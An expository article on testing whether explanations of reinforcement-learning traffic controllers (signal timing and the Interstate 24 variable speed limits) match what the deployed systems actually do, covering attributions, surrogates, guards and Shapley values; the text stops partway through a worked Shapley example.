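# Checking explanations of reinforcement-learning traffic controllers against what the controllers do

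## What a learned traffic controller is and what an explanation of it claims

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Researchers have applied it to traffic lights, driving systems and variable speed limits such as those on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Cities have mostly used simpler schemes for their signals. In *The Real Deal*, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) describe fixed timetables computed from past traffic and fixed rules that react when a detector registers a vehicle. In 2022 they knew of no signal controller trained by reinforcement learning that had gone into service, and they listed the difficulty of interpreting such controllers as one of the obstacles to deployment.

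The learned rule is usually a neural network, and people cannot tell from its stored numbers why a light turned green. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that FRAP, a published signal controller, carries out about 184,000 arithmetic operations per decision. Several methods therefore produce explanations of what these networks do. An operator who must approve, audit or override a controller has good reason to want an explanation, but it can be wrong. The verifiability gap is the difference between an explanation of a controller and what anyone has confirmed about that controller in operation. Engineers can narrow this gap by testing the explanation. They can also check the controller without an explanation, for instance through formal verification, which proves mathematically that a stated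 property holds for every input in a stated set.

### One junction as a learning problem

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) studies a controller at a junction of four roads with eight incoming lanes in total, in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves every vehicle individually. Every five seconds the controller receives an observation of 21 numbers. Four mark the current phase, one records whether that phase has lasted its minimum green time, and the other sixteen give each lane's density (how full it is near the stop line) and queue. *VissimRL* (2026) defines a phase as a set of traffic movements that can proceed together without conflict. The action is to choose one of four phases, with two seconds of yellow at every change. The reward is the change in total waiting time, counted as negative when waiting time grows. The policy is the rule that maps each observation to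 an action.

Training repeats a loop, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes for SUMO. The program reads the state of the traffic, works out which phases the signal rules allow, has the network pick one, and applies it while the simulated vehicles move. It stores the observation, the action and the reward. At the end of each run, it adjusts the network so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. Gozlan and Goldman trained their controller for 100,000 decisions, or almost six days of simulated traffic. Few cities would allow this training at a real junction, since an untrained network picks phases more or less at random.

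A controller that took only the next reward into account would do badly, because clearing one queue can fill the road towards the next junction. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. With Gozlan and Goldman's γ of 0.99 and their five-second steps, a reward five minutes ahead counts about 55 per cent as much as an immediate one. A value function estimates the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

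A value-based controller, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), computes Q for every phase and picks the phase with the highest Q. A policy-based controller outputs a probability for each phase, say 0.7 for east–west traffic and 0.1 for each of the other three. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO) as one of the most widely adopted ways to train such a controller. Once deployed, the controller may pick a phase at random according to these probabilities or, like Gozlan and Goldman's, always pick the most probable one.

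An explanation has to account for a forecast of waiting time in a value-based controller and a probability in a policy-based one. Gozlan and Goldman convert Q-scores into probabilities with a standard formula, the softmax, so that one explanation method fits both. But a controller that always picks the phase with the top score never uses those probabilities. They also depend on the unit of measurement. Measuring waiting time in minutes instead of seconds brings the probabilities closer to equal without changing which phase the controller picks.

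### Three kinds of explanation

Most explanations of these controllers are post hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify them. Three forms of explanation recur in work on traffic. A controller that has just given green to east–west traffic can illustrate all three.

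An attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the decision. In words, it might read, "The queue on the eastern approach mattered most for this choice." Many attributions use Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing credit.

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a short formula, built to imitate the policy and explain it. An example is the rule "The controller gives green to the phase with the highest pressure, with a small bonus for the phase already running." Pressure is the difference between the queues before and after the junction. Xie and colleagues obtained a rule much like this for a junction in Hangzhou. They had a language model propose candidate formulas and used a search to keep those that best matched a trained network's choices and travel times. They intended the rule as a replacement controller, but it also serves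 as an explanation of the network it imitates.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before or alongside its action as its stated reasons for that action. For example, a model might write, "The eastern queue is the longest, so green for east–west traffic will clear the most vehicles." Controllers built on language models produce such traces. *OracleTSC* (2026) trains a language model to run signals and includes a trace in which the model writes of "a potential for efficient traffic flow by prioritizing the farthest segments" and then names a phase.

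All of these example sentences concern the choice of phase. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish such behaviour from outcomes (the consequences of acting) and predictions (estimates of those consequences). In their example, a self-driving car turns right because a road sign points right, at a junction where turning left would have been just as short. The sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the length of the trip. Similarly, the eastern queue may explain a green light without explaining any fall in waiting time.

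### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is the share of states, drawn from a stated set, in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the policy. The Hangzhou rule of Xie and colleagues has a fidelity of 0.93, but MaxPressure, a classic hand-written rule that nobody had fitted to this network, already reaches 0.81. Part of the difference comes from offsets that Xie and colleagues tuned on the same recorded states they used for scoring. Cheng and colleagues use "fidelity" differently, for the loss of performance when a researcher removes the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical.

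An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the action, and plausible to the extent that it seems right to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many authors conflate the two. Their warning was about language processing, but it also applies to traffic controllers. They argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it.

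This could happen at the junction if, in training, the eastern queue had always grown long by the time north–south traffic had used up its minimum green. A network could then earn good rewards by ignoring queues and switching to east–west as soon as the minimum-green input changes. Beechey and colleagues point out that some ways of computing Shapley values credit an unused input when it is correlated with a used one, so an attribution might still credit the eastern queue. The engineer on duty sees fourteen cars waiting in the east and three in the north, and agrees with the attribution. But the network would still pick east–west if the eastern queue were set to zero in the input and nothing else changed.

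A surrogate that gives green to the longest queue would be just as misleading about this network, even if it matched every recorded choice and so had a fidelity of 1. The error would become apparent if a concert filled the northern approach one evening and the light kept turning green for an empty road.

### The comparisons a full check needs

A full check has to connect the explanation to the vehicles on the road, and this takes three comparisons.

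One way to check an explanation is to compare it with the policy network. Anyone with access to the network can do this at a desk by changing an input and seeing whether the network's choice changes as the explanation predicts. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention.

Another distinction is between the policy network and the deployed controller, which includes everything that determines the action on the road. Besides the network, that means the processing of detector signals, the operator's settings, and often an action mask, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. It may also include safety guards, fixed rules that can change the chosen action before it reaches the road. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, the mask applies ring-and-barrier rules, an American convention that restricts which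 movements may have green together and in what order. If the mask has left only the east–west phase, the eastern queue did not affect which phase the policy chose, however large its attribution score.

Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, enforced similar rules after the network chose a phase, instead of before, in simulations built from signal plans in Tempe and Bullhead City. Some of their rule sets barred about 43 per cent of phase changes. When the network requested a barred change, the current phase stayed on. An explanation of the network's request would then explain a phase that the signals never showed.

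The last comparison is between a controller's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in real traffic. Rafi and colleagues split the possible mismatch into what the detectors report, how the signal carries out an action, how vehicles move, and what the city wants to reward. They introduced each mismatch separately, and each one made trained controllers perform worse. A delay of 20 to 60 seconds between decision and signal change did the most harm. Their "real" traffic was a second simulation, which let them isolate each cause but doesn't show how large the mismatches are on an actual street.

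An explanation can describe a controller's network accurately and still be of little use to the person operating it. Gozlan and Goldman placed a stationary vehicle in the northbound lane, upstream of the detectors, for ten simulated minutes. A queue grew behind it, but the controller's queue reading stayed low. An attribution that faithfully described how the network used that reading would not have shown the operator that the lane was blocked.

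### Testing a reason that nobody knows

No label gives the true reason for a decision by an image classifier or a signal controller, so an explanation cannot be checked the way a classifier's output is checked against a photograph's label, such as "cat". Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An expert's opinion about the correct phase does not help either, since it describes what the network ought to do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

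Different reasons can lead to the same action, so watching the controller is not enough to tell why it acts. Beechey and colleagues imagine two versions of their car. Car A follows only the direction on the road sign. Car B turns right if it reads either "right" or a distance of ten miles. When the whole sign is visible, both cars turn right every time. When the direction is hidden, A turns at random while B still turns right.

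To check an explanation, we have to derive a prediction from it that could fail, then intervene to test it. If an attribution gives the eastern queue most of the credit for the chosen phase, emptying that queue should change the choice or at least lower that phase's score. A surrogate should still agree with the policy in states not used to build it. If a reasoning trace gives the eastern queue as the reason for an action, replacing that reason in the text should change the action.

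Researchers have often skipped this step. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that influence a network. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Many people believed, for example, that agents playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to aim at tunnels in the wall. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlighted pattern did not move with the tunnel.

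In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) used such predictions to test language models' explanations of policies trained for Crafter, an open-world game. Another language model graded each explanation's fluency and derived five predictions from it, of the form "after this change to the state, the policy will do that". The researchers then ran the policy on the changed state to check each prediction. Explanations from a plain language model scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14 per cent of the predictions came true. Some predictions may have been poor readings of the explanations, but fluency was still no guide to whether an explanation fitted the policy.

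A failed prediction can also mislead. Setting the eastern queue to zero while the density input stays at its maximum describes a lane packed with cars, none of them waiting. The network may not have been trained on such inputs, so its response may mean little. Atrey and colleagues dealt with the same problem by changing the state of the game instead of the pixels on the screen. For traffic, this means removing the cars in the simulator and letting every reading change accordingly. Because any single test can mislead in this way, and because an explanation always simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness as a matter of degree, for particular models and ranges of input.

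### Why a junction is harder to check than an image classifier

A signal controller's choice determines which cars are still waiting five seconds later, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph. An explanation of the controller can look accurate in open loop, where engineers record the controller's output without applying it, but fail in closed loop, where the output changes the traffic that the controller observes next.

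In experiments by Xie and colleagues, an imitation's fidelity on recorded states was a poor guide to how it performed in control. They imitated EcoLight, a controller that only decides whether to keep the current phase or switch to the next. Their imitation agreed with EcoLight in 84 per cent of recorded states, the best match for any controller they tried. When it controlled the simulated junctions, average travel time was about 18 per cent longer than under EcoLight, which they attribute to accumulating switching errors. Results varied widely, and in 15 of 35 cases the imitation did at least as well as the original. Another imitation, which could pick any phase, agreed with EcoLight in only 48 per cent of states but shortened travel time by about 23 per cent.

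The effects of a choice also arrive late. A long green for one approach may block the next junction five minutes later, and by then a controller that chooses every five seconds has made sixty more choices. The traffic record alone does not show which choice caused the jam.

Chen and colleagues describe networks in which each junction's controller learns separately and treats the others as part of its environment. Retraining one controller changes the traffic that reaches the others, so last month's check of a surrogate may not cover the states that now arise.

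Engineers can test claims about what the network computes at any time by feeding it altered inputs. Testing the claim that an east–west green saved more waiting than a north–south green would have saved requires running the alternative. This can't be done on the street, because once east–west traffic has had its green, the same cars will not line up again so that north–south can go first. Gozlan and Goldman's method simulates other phases from the current state, so its results depend on how closely the simulator matches the street.

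## What runs on the road: network, filters and operators

### What has gone into service

Researchers have tested most learned signal controllers only in simulators. Two years after the review by Chen and colleagues, *GuideLight* (2024) still reported none in service, partly because researchers had ignored what real junctions require. Almost all learned controllers could jump from any phase to any other, whereas real signals usually run through the phases in a fixed order that drivers can follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* still listed obstacles to deployment in March 2026. In the same month, *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented a controller that keeps the phases in order and only lengthens or shortens each green by a few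 seconds. It was tested on a simulated copy of five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. One controller reported to be in use on real roads is Traffic-R1, a language model trained partly through reinforcement learning, whose developers say it runs signals for real drivers.

Several cities have installed signal systems that they or the press call AI. At a busy junction in San Anselmo, California, a controller tracks cars, bicycles and pedestrians and runs up to ten simulations a second to choose among permitted signal plans. It went into service in August 2025 and cut time spent at the junction by about 30 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). In Beijing's Haidian district, a system built on a large AI model sets the lights at 19 junctions and can draw up about 200 timing plans in 50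 seconds, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯* (2026). The Chaoyang district uses five software agents to control 62 junctions, and Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口* (2026) reports that delay fell by an average of at least 15 per cent at the main ones. None of these accounts mentions reinforcement learning. They give results but no decision rule or log of decisions, so an outsider could not test an explanation of any of these controllers.

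Even when a traffic-control algorithm uses no machine learning, other parts of the system can affect what data it receives and whether its timings reach the signals. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino et al., 2022) describes a trial at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, for two hours around noon on four days in June 2021. The algorithm planned ahead with an explicit model of traffic. Where an approach had no good detector, the algorithm received a constant based on past traffic, and a separate program checked each new timing before sending it to the signals. If someone had explained a long green by "the queue on this approach", that queue could have been the constant rather than a measurement.

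Reinforcement learning reached the highway sooner. For five days in November 2022, a consortium of four universities, working with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, tested learned cruise control on 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24. Vanderbilt University (2023) reported preliminary results showing that a single equipped car could influence the driving of up to 20 cars around it. The speed limit signs on the same highway have run on a learned policy since 8 March 2024. No other learned traffic controller in service has such a detailed public record.

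### From radar reading to network output

Electronic variable speed limit signs lower the limit ahead of a queue so that drivers don't reach it at full speed. The Tennessee Department of Transportation runs them on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, which carry about 160,000 vehicles a day. The signs hang from 67 gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. They went live on 20 June 2023, according to the timeline of I-24 MOTION, a camera testbed on the same road, and at first they followed hand-written rules. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned system that replaced those rules.

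One policy network serves all 67 gantries. Every 30 seconds it picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each gantry from five inputs:

- the traffic speed at the sensor assigned to the gantry, usually just downstream of it
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time that vehicles cover the detector
- the traffic speed at the next gantry upstream, which approaching drivers reach earlier
- the occupancy at that upstream gantry
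- the limit already chosen for the next gantry downstream.

The last input is the limit chosen at the next gantry downstream, so the system has to work upstream. It starts at the gantry furthest downstream, entering 70 because that gantry has no downstream neighbour, and passes each chosen limit to the next gantry upstream.

The system processes speeds and occupancies before the network receives them. Sixty radar units report an average speed per lane every 30 seconds. The system combines the lanes, giving busier ones more weight, averages the result over 90 seconds, and fills in missing readings from neighbouring ones. Some places have more sensors than gantries, so it also has to pick one sensor per gantry. In *MARVEL*, an earlier paper on the policy, Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023) used the sensor with the highest occupancy, or the one with the lowest speed if all occupancies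 were equal. An attribution to "speed" may therefore refer to one sensor now and another a minute later.

The training took place in a simulator, on seven miles of highway with eight gantries and one busy on-ramp. The researchers assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs. In the *MARVEL* paper, the reward for each gantry is a weighted sum of three terms:

r = 0.2 r₁ + 0.3 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

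The first term, r₁, is −10 whenever traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the gantry shows any limit other than 30 mph. The second rewards limits that step down smoothly towards a queue and penalises any limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream. The third increases with the measured traffic speed.

### The filters between the network and the sign

A penalty discourages a forbidden choice but doesn't rule it out, so the engineers surrounded the network with fixed rules. One of them acts before the choice. An American manual on road signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring gantries when limits step down towards slow traffic. If d is the limit passed back from the gantry downstream, the action mask removes every option a for which

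a > d + 10.

With 30 downstream, the network can choose only 30 or 40. Limits may rise by any amount in the direction of travel.

The other rules are safety guards, which act after the choice. The traffic management centre requires that the signs stay close to the actual speed of traffic, partly so that motorists can make sense of them. A speed-matching guard enforces this at the two ends of the scale. If v is the measured speed and f(v) is v rounded up to a multiple of 10, the limit V becomes

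- V = min(d + 10, f(v)) if the network picks 30
- V = f(v) if the network picks 70 and occupancy is at or above a set threshold
- V = the network's own choice in all other cases.

The guard keeps the results of the first two formulas between 30 and 70.

Suppose traffic at a gantry moves at 43 mph, the next gantry downstream has a limit of 30, and the network selects 30. Rounding 43 up gives 50, so drivers see a limit of min(30 + 10, 50) = 40. An attribution method applied to the network would explain why it selected 30, perhaps by pointing to the low limit downstream. Even if it described the network perfectly, it would not explain the 40 that drivers saw, which comes from the guard's formula.

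This case is not rare. The lowest limit any gantry can have is 30, so d + 10 is always at least 40, and the guard can leave the network's choice of 30 unchanged only if traffic is moving at about 30 mph or slower. In training, though, the reward encouraged the network to pick 30 at any speed up to 35 mph. At 33 mph, a network that has learned to do this picks 30, but the sign shows 40. Someone who knew only the reward and the network would predict the wrong sign every time traffic was moving at between about 30 and 35 mph.

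The guard's result also becomes an input to the gantry upstream. In the example, that gantry receives 40 as its fifth input instead of the 30 the network picked, so its mask also allows 50, which 30 would have excluded. An explanation of that gantry's choice may therefore have to include a correction made half a mile downstream.

After all the gantries in one direction have a limit, the system goes through them again and applies the legal maximum for each segment:

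V′ = min(V, Vmax).

Most segments have a maximum of 70 mph, but some have 65 or 55. Operators at the traffic management centre can also set their own maximum for road works or special events, but it is applied after the network has chosen a limit, so the network doesn't take it into account. If an operator caps one gantry at 50 on a clear morning, the network has already picked 70 there and passed 70 upstream. The gantry upstream may then show 70, and drivers would meet a drop of 20 mph. The published steps don't prevent this, but operators can cap the neighbouring gantries too, and the centre's software checks the limits against the constraints before posting them.

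A final pass removes what the engineers call bounces of order one, where a single gantry shows a higher limit than both of its neighbours. In the direction of travel, 30, 60, 50 is such a bounce. The debounce guard replaces the middle value with

V″ = max(V′d, V′u),

the higher of the two neighbouring limits, so the drivers see 30, 50, 50. A longer bump, such as 30, 60, 50, 40, may stay. There is some doubt about this formula, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in a shorter paper on the same deployment, had given the rule as the lower of the two limits. The signs would then show 30, 30, 50. A reader who wanted to predict a sign from the published descriptions would have to know which paper matches the software.

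### How often the network's choice stood

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each guard intervened between 8 March and 8 September 2024, over 34,032,683 decisions. The total is large mostly because each of the 67 gantries makes two decisions a minute regardless of traffic, which adds up to about 193,000 a day. The table gives daily averages as percentages. Its lower half excludes the six gantries in each direction that have a maximum below 70 mph.

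| Gantries and period | Network's choice stood | Changed by speed matching | Changed by maximum limit | Changed by debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all gantries | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| Eastbound, all gantries | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Westbound peak, all gantries | 78.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Eastbound peak, all gantries | 84.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Westbound, without lower maximums | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
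| Eastbound, without lower maximums | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Westbound peak, without lower maximums | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Eastbound peak, without lower maximums | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

The most widely repeated figure is 98 per cent, which Gigax, in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, gives as the system's "effectiveness". It is a whole-day average for gantries with the standard maximum. For most of the day traffic flows freely, the network picks 70, and the guards have nothing to correct. At the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one choice in seven even at those gantries. People are more likely to ask for an explanation of a limit in heavy traffic than of a 70 on a clear road.

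The maximum-limit corrections are the easiest to account for. The policy treats all gantries as identical and has no input for the legal maximum, so at a gantry capped at 55 it picks 70 whenever the road is clear, and the guard lowers it to 55. An explanation of the sign only needs to add "because the maximum here is 55". Speed matching is harder to account for because it depends on the same measured speed that an attribution would score.

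The table does not show how often the mask mattered, because Zhang and colleagues counted the network's output after masking as the policy's own choice. If the network ranked 60 highest but the mask left only 30 and 40, a resulting 40 is listed in the column of choices that stood. Simulation provides some indirect evidence. In the *MARVEL* paper, Zhang and colleagues ran the policy without a mask on 34 simulated gantries, and in three test scenarios it broke the step-down rule between zero and two times on average in a three-hour run. A mask would have changed few of its choices there. But the simulation did not include the stop-and-go waves that pass along the real highway on most mornings, and the real mask works with limits that the speed-matching guard may have changed.

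### Trials, releases and crash figures

The policy first ran on the highway in open loop. From 1 January to 8 March 2024, it received live sensor data, and the engineers recorded its limits without showing them to drivers. On the morning of 8 January, rush-hour congestion began at about 5:30, and a crash at about 9:10 caused a second jam. The policy lowered its limits for both, although its training had included no crashes. A trial like this can expose silly or illegal limits before drivers see them, but it can't show how traffic would have responded to the policy, because drivers still saw limits set by the older rules.

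Developers first debug each new version of the software with real-time data at Vanderbilt, where it runs for about a month in a test environment while they watch its decisions. Next they connect it to the traffic management centre's software and go through a checklist of expected responses. The version takes over the signs only after these tests, and a copy runs at Vanderbilt so that engineers can spot disruptions. By December 2024 the team had put 16 releases through this process. Some added functions or data feeds, and others refined the speed limit algorithm.

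After launch, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned controller with the older rules on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. They measured how often a gantry showed 30 to a car that would drop below 30 mph before the next gantry. The learned controller did so in 88.6 per cent of cases and the rules in 74.4 per cent, with false warnings below 2 per cent for both. The comparison isn't symmetrical, because the rules ran in open loop on traffic that the learned controller's signs had already influenced, but this doesn't obviously favour either side. The learned controller also reacted faster to unexpected jams, on average within a minute of their start, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rules.

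The same experiment shows that checking a controller with its own sensors can overstate its success. The 88.6 per cent comes from I-24 MOTION's cameras, which record traffic in much finer detail than the radar units. When the researchers scored the same decisions against the radar data the controller had used as input, the success rate was 98.0 per cent. The radar averages smooth over many of the short slowdowns that the controller missed, so the radar-based score doesn't count them as misses.

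The crash figures are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared the year after the signs went live in June 2023 with the year before. They separated crashes that happened while the nearest gantry showed a reduced limit from crashes at other times. For the earlier year, they ran sensor data through the algorithm to find when it would have reduced the limit. Crashes under reduced limits fell by 14 per cent, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, and crashes at other times rose by 12 per cent, from 23.6 to 26.5. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6. The paper's summary reports a 26 per cent reduction, which seems to be the 14 per cent fall plus the 12 per cent rise. Total crashes rose from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent.

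The learned policy ran the signs for only about the last three and a half months of that year, and the hand-written rules ran them before that. Zhang and colleagues pooled the two periods to get a larger sample. A later summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), also reports 14 per cent fewer crashes, from a year and a half of data. But another of the department's summaries (2026) lists emergency pull-offs, longer ramps, lane control signs and better traffic signals among the changes made to the corridor between 2018 and 2025. Even with more data, it would be difficult to say how much of any fall in crashes was due to the learned policy.

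### Why good results do not confirm an explanation

Even if the signs did prevent crashes, that would not show that the controller works for the reasons its explanation gives. The crash figures pool results from a neural network and a set of hand-written rules, which arrive at their limits in quite different ways. Because the figures don't separate the two, they can't be used to decide between explanations of the network.

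The same problem remains for results due to the learned controller alone. One engineer might say that the network lowers the speed limit because speed has dropped, and another that it does so because occupancy has risen. In a jam the two nearly always happen together, so both explanations predict the same timely warning and the same success rate. They predict different behaviour when a slow lorry crosses an otherwise empty road, or when a sensor reports the wrong occupancy. Engineers could find out which explanation is right by changing one of the two inputs, but not by counting crashes or warnings for another year.

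Some of the sensible behaviour may not come from the network. The signs track the speed of traffic partly because of the speed-matching guard, and they step down smoothly partly because the mask rules out abrupt drops. An observer at the roadside would attribute both behaviours to the policy.

Some staff at the traffic management centre already treat a reduced limit on the signs at an unusual time or place as a hint of a crash, and turn a nearby camera towards the spot. This is a sound use of the controller because the camera shows within seconds whether there has been a crash. Staff have no comparable way to check a claim about why the network chose a limit of 40.

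### An explanation belongs to one version

A change to any part of the deployed controller, from the radar average to the last guard, can make an explanation out of date. In a calculation after the fact, Zhang and colleagues replaced the controller's radar input with speeds from I-24 MOTION's cameras. The algorithm was the same, but it gave different limits because its inputs were different, and its success rate at warnings rose from 88.6 to 94.0 per cent. An explanation such as "at this place and time, the controller chose 50 because of the speed" could therefore be true with one set of sensors and false with the other.

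A change to the guards could alter the signs while every statement about the network stayed true. For example, if the engineers lowered the occupancy threshold in the speed-matching guard, it would replace more of the network's 70s with lower limits, but an attribution computed from the network would stay the same.

To explain this policy in the *MARVEL* paper, Zhang and colleagues defined six kinds of change, such as a gantry going from 70 to 30, and computed attributions for five examples of each. They found that the network relied mostly on current speed and occupancy when a jam formed, and more on the downstream gantry's limit in the stretch leading up to a jam. The thirty examples came from the simulator, from a version without the mask, and from before the engineers added the safety guards. Sensor data in the simulator covered 60 seconds instead of 90. The explanation may well hold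 for the network on the highway, but we can't tell from the explanation alone.

An explanation should therefore give the version number of the software it describes. With 16 releases by the end of 2024, an undated statement about "the I-24 controller" could refer to any of several versions. The month of testing before each release would be a natural time to repeat the checks on an explanation, using the same live data.

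### What outsiders can check

The Tennessee project is far ahead of the signal pilots in what it has made public. Lab-Work's *MARL-Based VSL Controllers*, a public code repository, contains the trained policy, the mask, the guards and a recording of roughly 20,000 decisions at the westbound gantries from 5 to 10 a.m. on Monday 22 April 2024. For each decision, the recording gives the five inputs, the policy's limit, the result of each guard's correction and the final limit. A script recomputes the limits by running the inputs through the policy and the guards.

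With this material, an outsider can do several things that no crash statistic allows:

- Running the script and comparing its output with the recording shows whether the published code accounts for the limits of that morning. It would also settle whether the debounce guard takes the higher or the lower neighbour.
- Changing one input at a time shows which of them the network responds to, and whether the attributions in the *MARVEL* paper hold on real traffic.
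- Switching off the mask and counting the choices that change would supply the number missing from the table of guard corrections.
- A surrogate can go through the same test twice, once against the policy's choice and once against the final limit.

The result of the last comparison could depend heavily on which column is used. On an average westbound peak, the network's choice was left unchanged in 78.4 per cent of decisions over all gantries. A surrogate with a fidelity of 1 to the masked network would therefore predict the signs correctly only 78.4 per cent of the time. To do better, it would also have to copy the guards, and there is little reason to leave them out because they are only a few lines of arithmetic.

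The release covers only one morning of traffic in one direction, and the software has changed since. The sensor readings come after the step that picks a sensor for each gantry and fills in missing values, so an error in that step would not show. The recording is also open loop, so an outsider who changes a speed limit can compute the next gantry's choice but not how drivers would respond.

No outside group appears to have published a check of this kind, although the network has only five inputs and is probably small enough even for mathematical proofs about its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list distilling the policy into a simpler form as future work, to find out its "internal control logic".

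## Explanations that say which inputs mattered

Early explanations of learned traffic controllers were mostly attributions. Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues noted in *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (2020) that little work had been done on explaining such controllers and that most of it used SHAP, a software package that scores inputs with Shapley values.

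Two settings of the same method can give the eastern queue scores of 0.5 and 1 for the same decision. Anyone checking a score therefore needs to know first what it measures under the setting used.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party can win a vote alone, but any two can. If the parties join a vote one at a time, the second to join always completes the majority, and each party is second in two of the six possible orders. Each party therefore gets a third of the credit, even the one with 2 seats.

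The general formula for player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i. The number of players is n, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the result the group achieves on its own. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what player i adds by joining the group.

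Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the whole result. Two players who always add the same amount must get the same score, and a player who never adds anything must get zero. The scores must be linear, so a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's scores in each game.

For a controller, the players are the inputs and the result is a number that the network outputs. Suppose the network gives east–west green a probability of 0.7, and the average over all recorded states is 0.25. The Shapley values then divide the difference of 0.45 among the inputs. Here v(S) is the probability the network would give if it received only the inputs in S. But a network with 21 inputs can't run on only six of them, so someone has to choose a rule for filling in the other fifteen, and the four conditions don't determine that rule.

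### What SHAP computes

SHAP uses a background set, usually a sample of recorded states. For a group S of inputs, it keeps their current readings and copies the other inputs from a background state. It runs the network on this mixture, repeats this with other background states, and averages the outputs to get v(S).

Doing this for every group can take a lot of computation, because n inputs form 2ⁿ groups. The Interstate 24 policy has five inputs and so 32 groups, but the junction controller with 21 inputs has about 2.1 million. A common version of SHAP tries a sample of groups and fits a linear model to the results, weighted so that its coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one network to estimate v(S) and another to output the scores directly. They prove that the scores would be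 exact if both networks were flexible enough and perfectly trained. In practice, errors in these two networks affect the explanation the engineer gets of the controller.

The background set also affects the scores. Suppose a network's output for east–west green equals the number of cars in the eastern queue, and 14 cars are waiting. If the background covers a whole day with an average queue of 3, the queue gets a credit of 11. If it covers only the evening peak, when the average is 14, the queue gets 0. Both results are valid, but they compare the current queue with different averages, so a published score means little without its background set.

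### Two detectors that always agree

A small example, adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), shows how much depends on the filling rule. An approach has two detectors, one for queue and one for occupancy. Each reads 1 when the approach is busy and −1 when it is quiet. The approach is busy half the time, so each detector's mean reading is 0. The two detectors always give the same reading. The policy's score for giving this approach green equals the queue reading and ignores occupancy. Both detectors now read 1, so the difference to divide between them is 1 − 0 = 1.

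One rule fills in a missing input from recorded states that match the known ones. If the queue is missing and occupancy is 1, every matching record has a queue of 1. This gives

- v(neither) = 0
- v(queue) = 1
- v(occupancy) = 1
- v(both) = 1.

With two players, each order has a weight of one half, so

φ(queue) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5
φ(occupancy) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5.

Occupancy gets half the credit although the policy never uses it.

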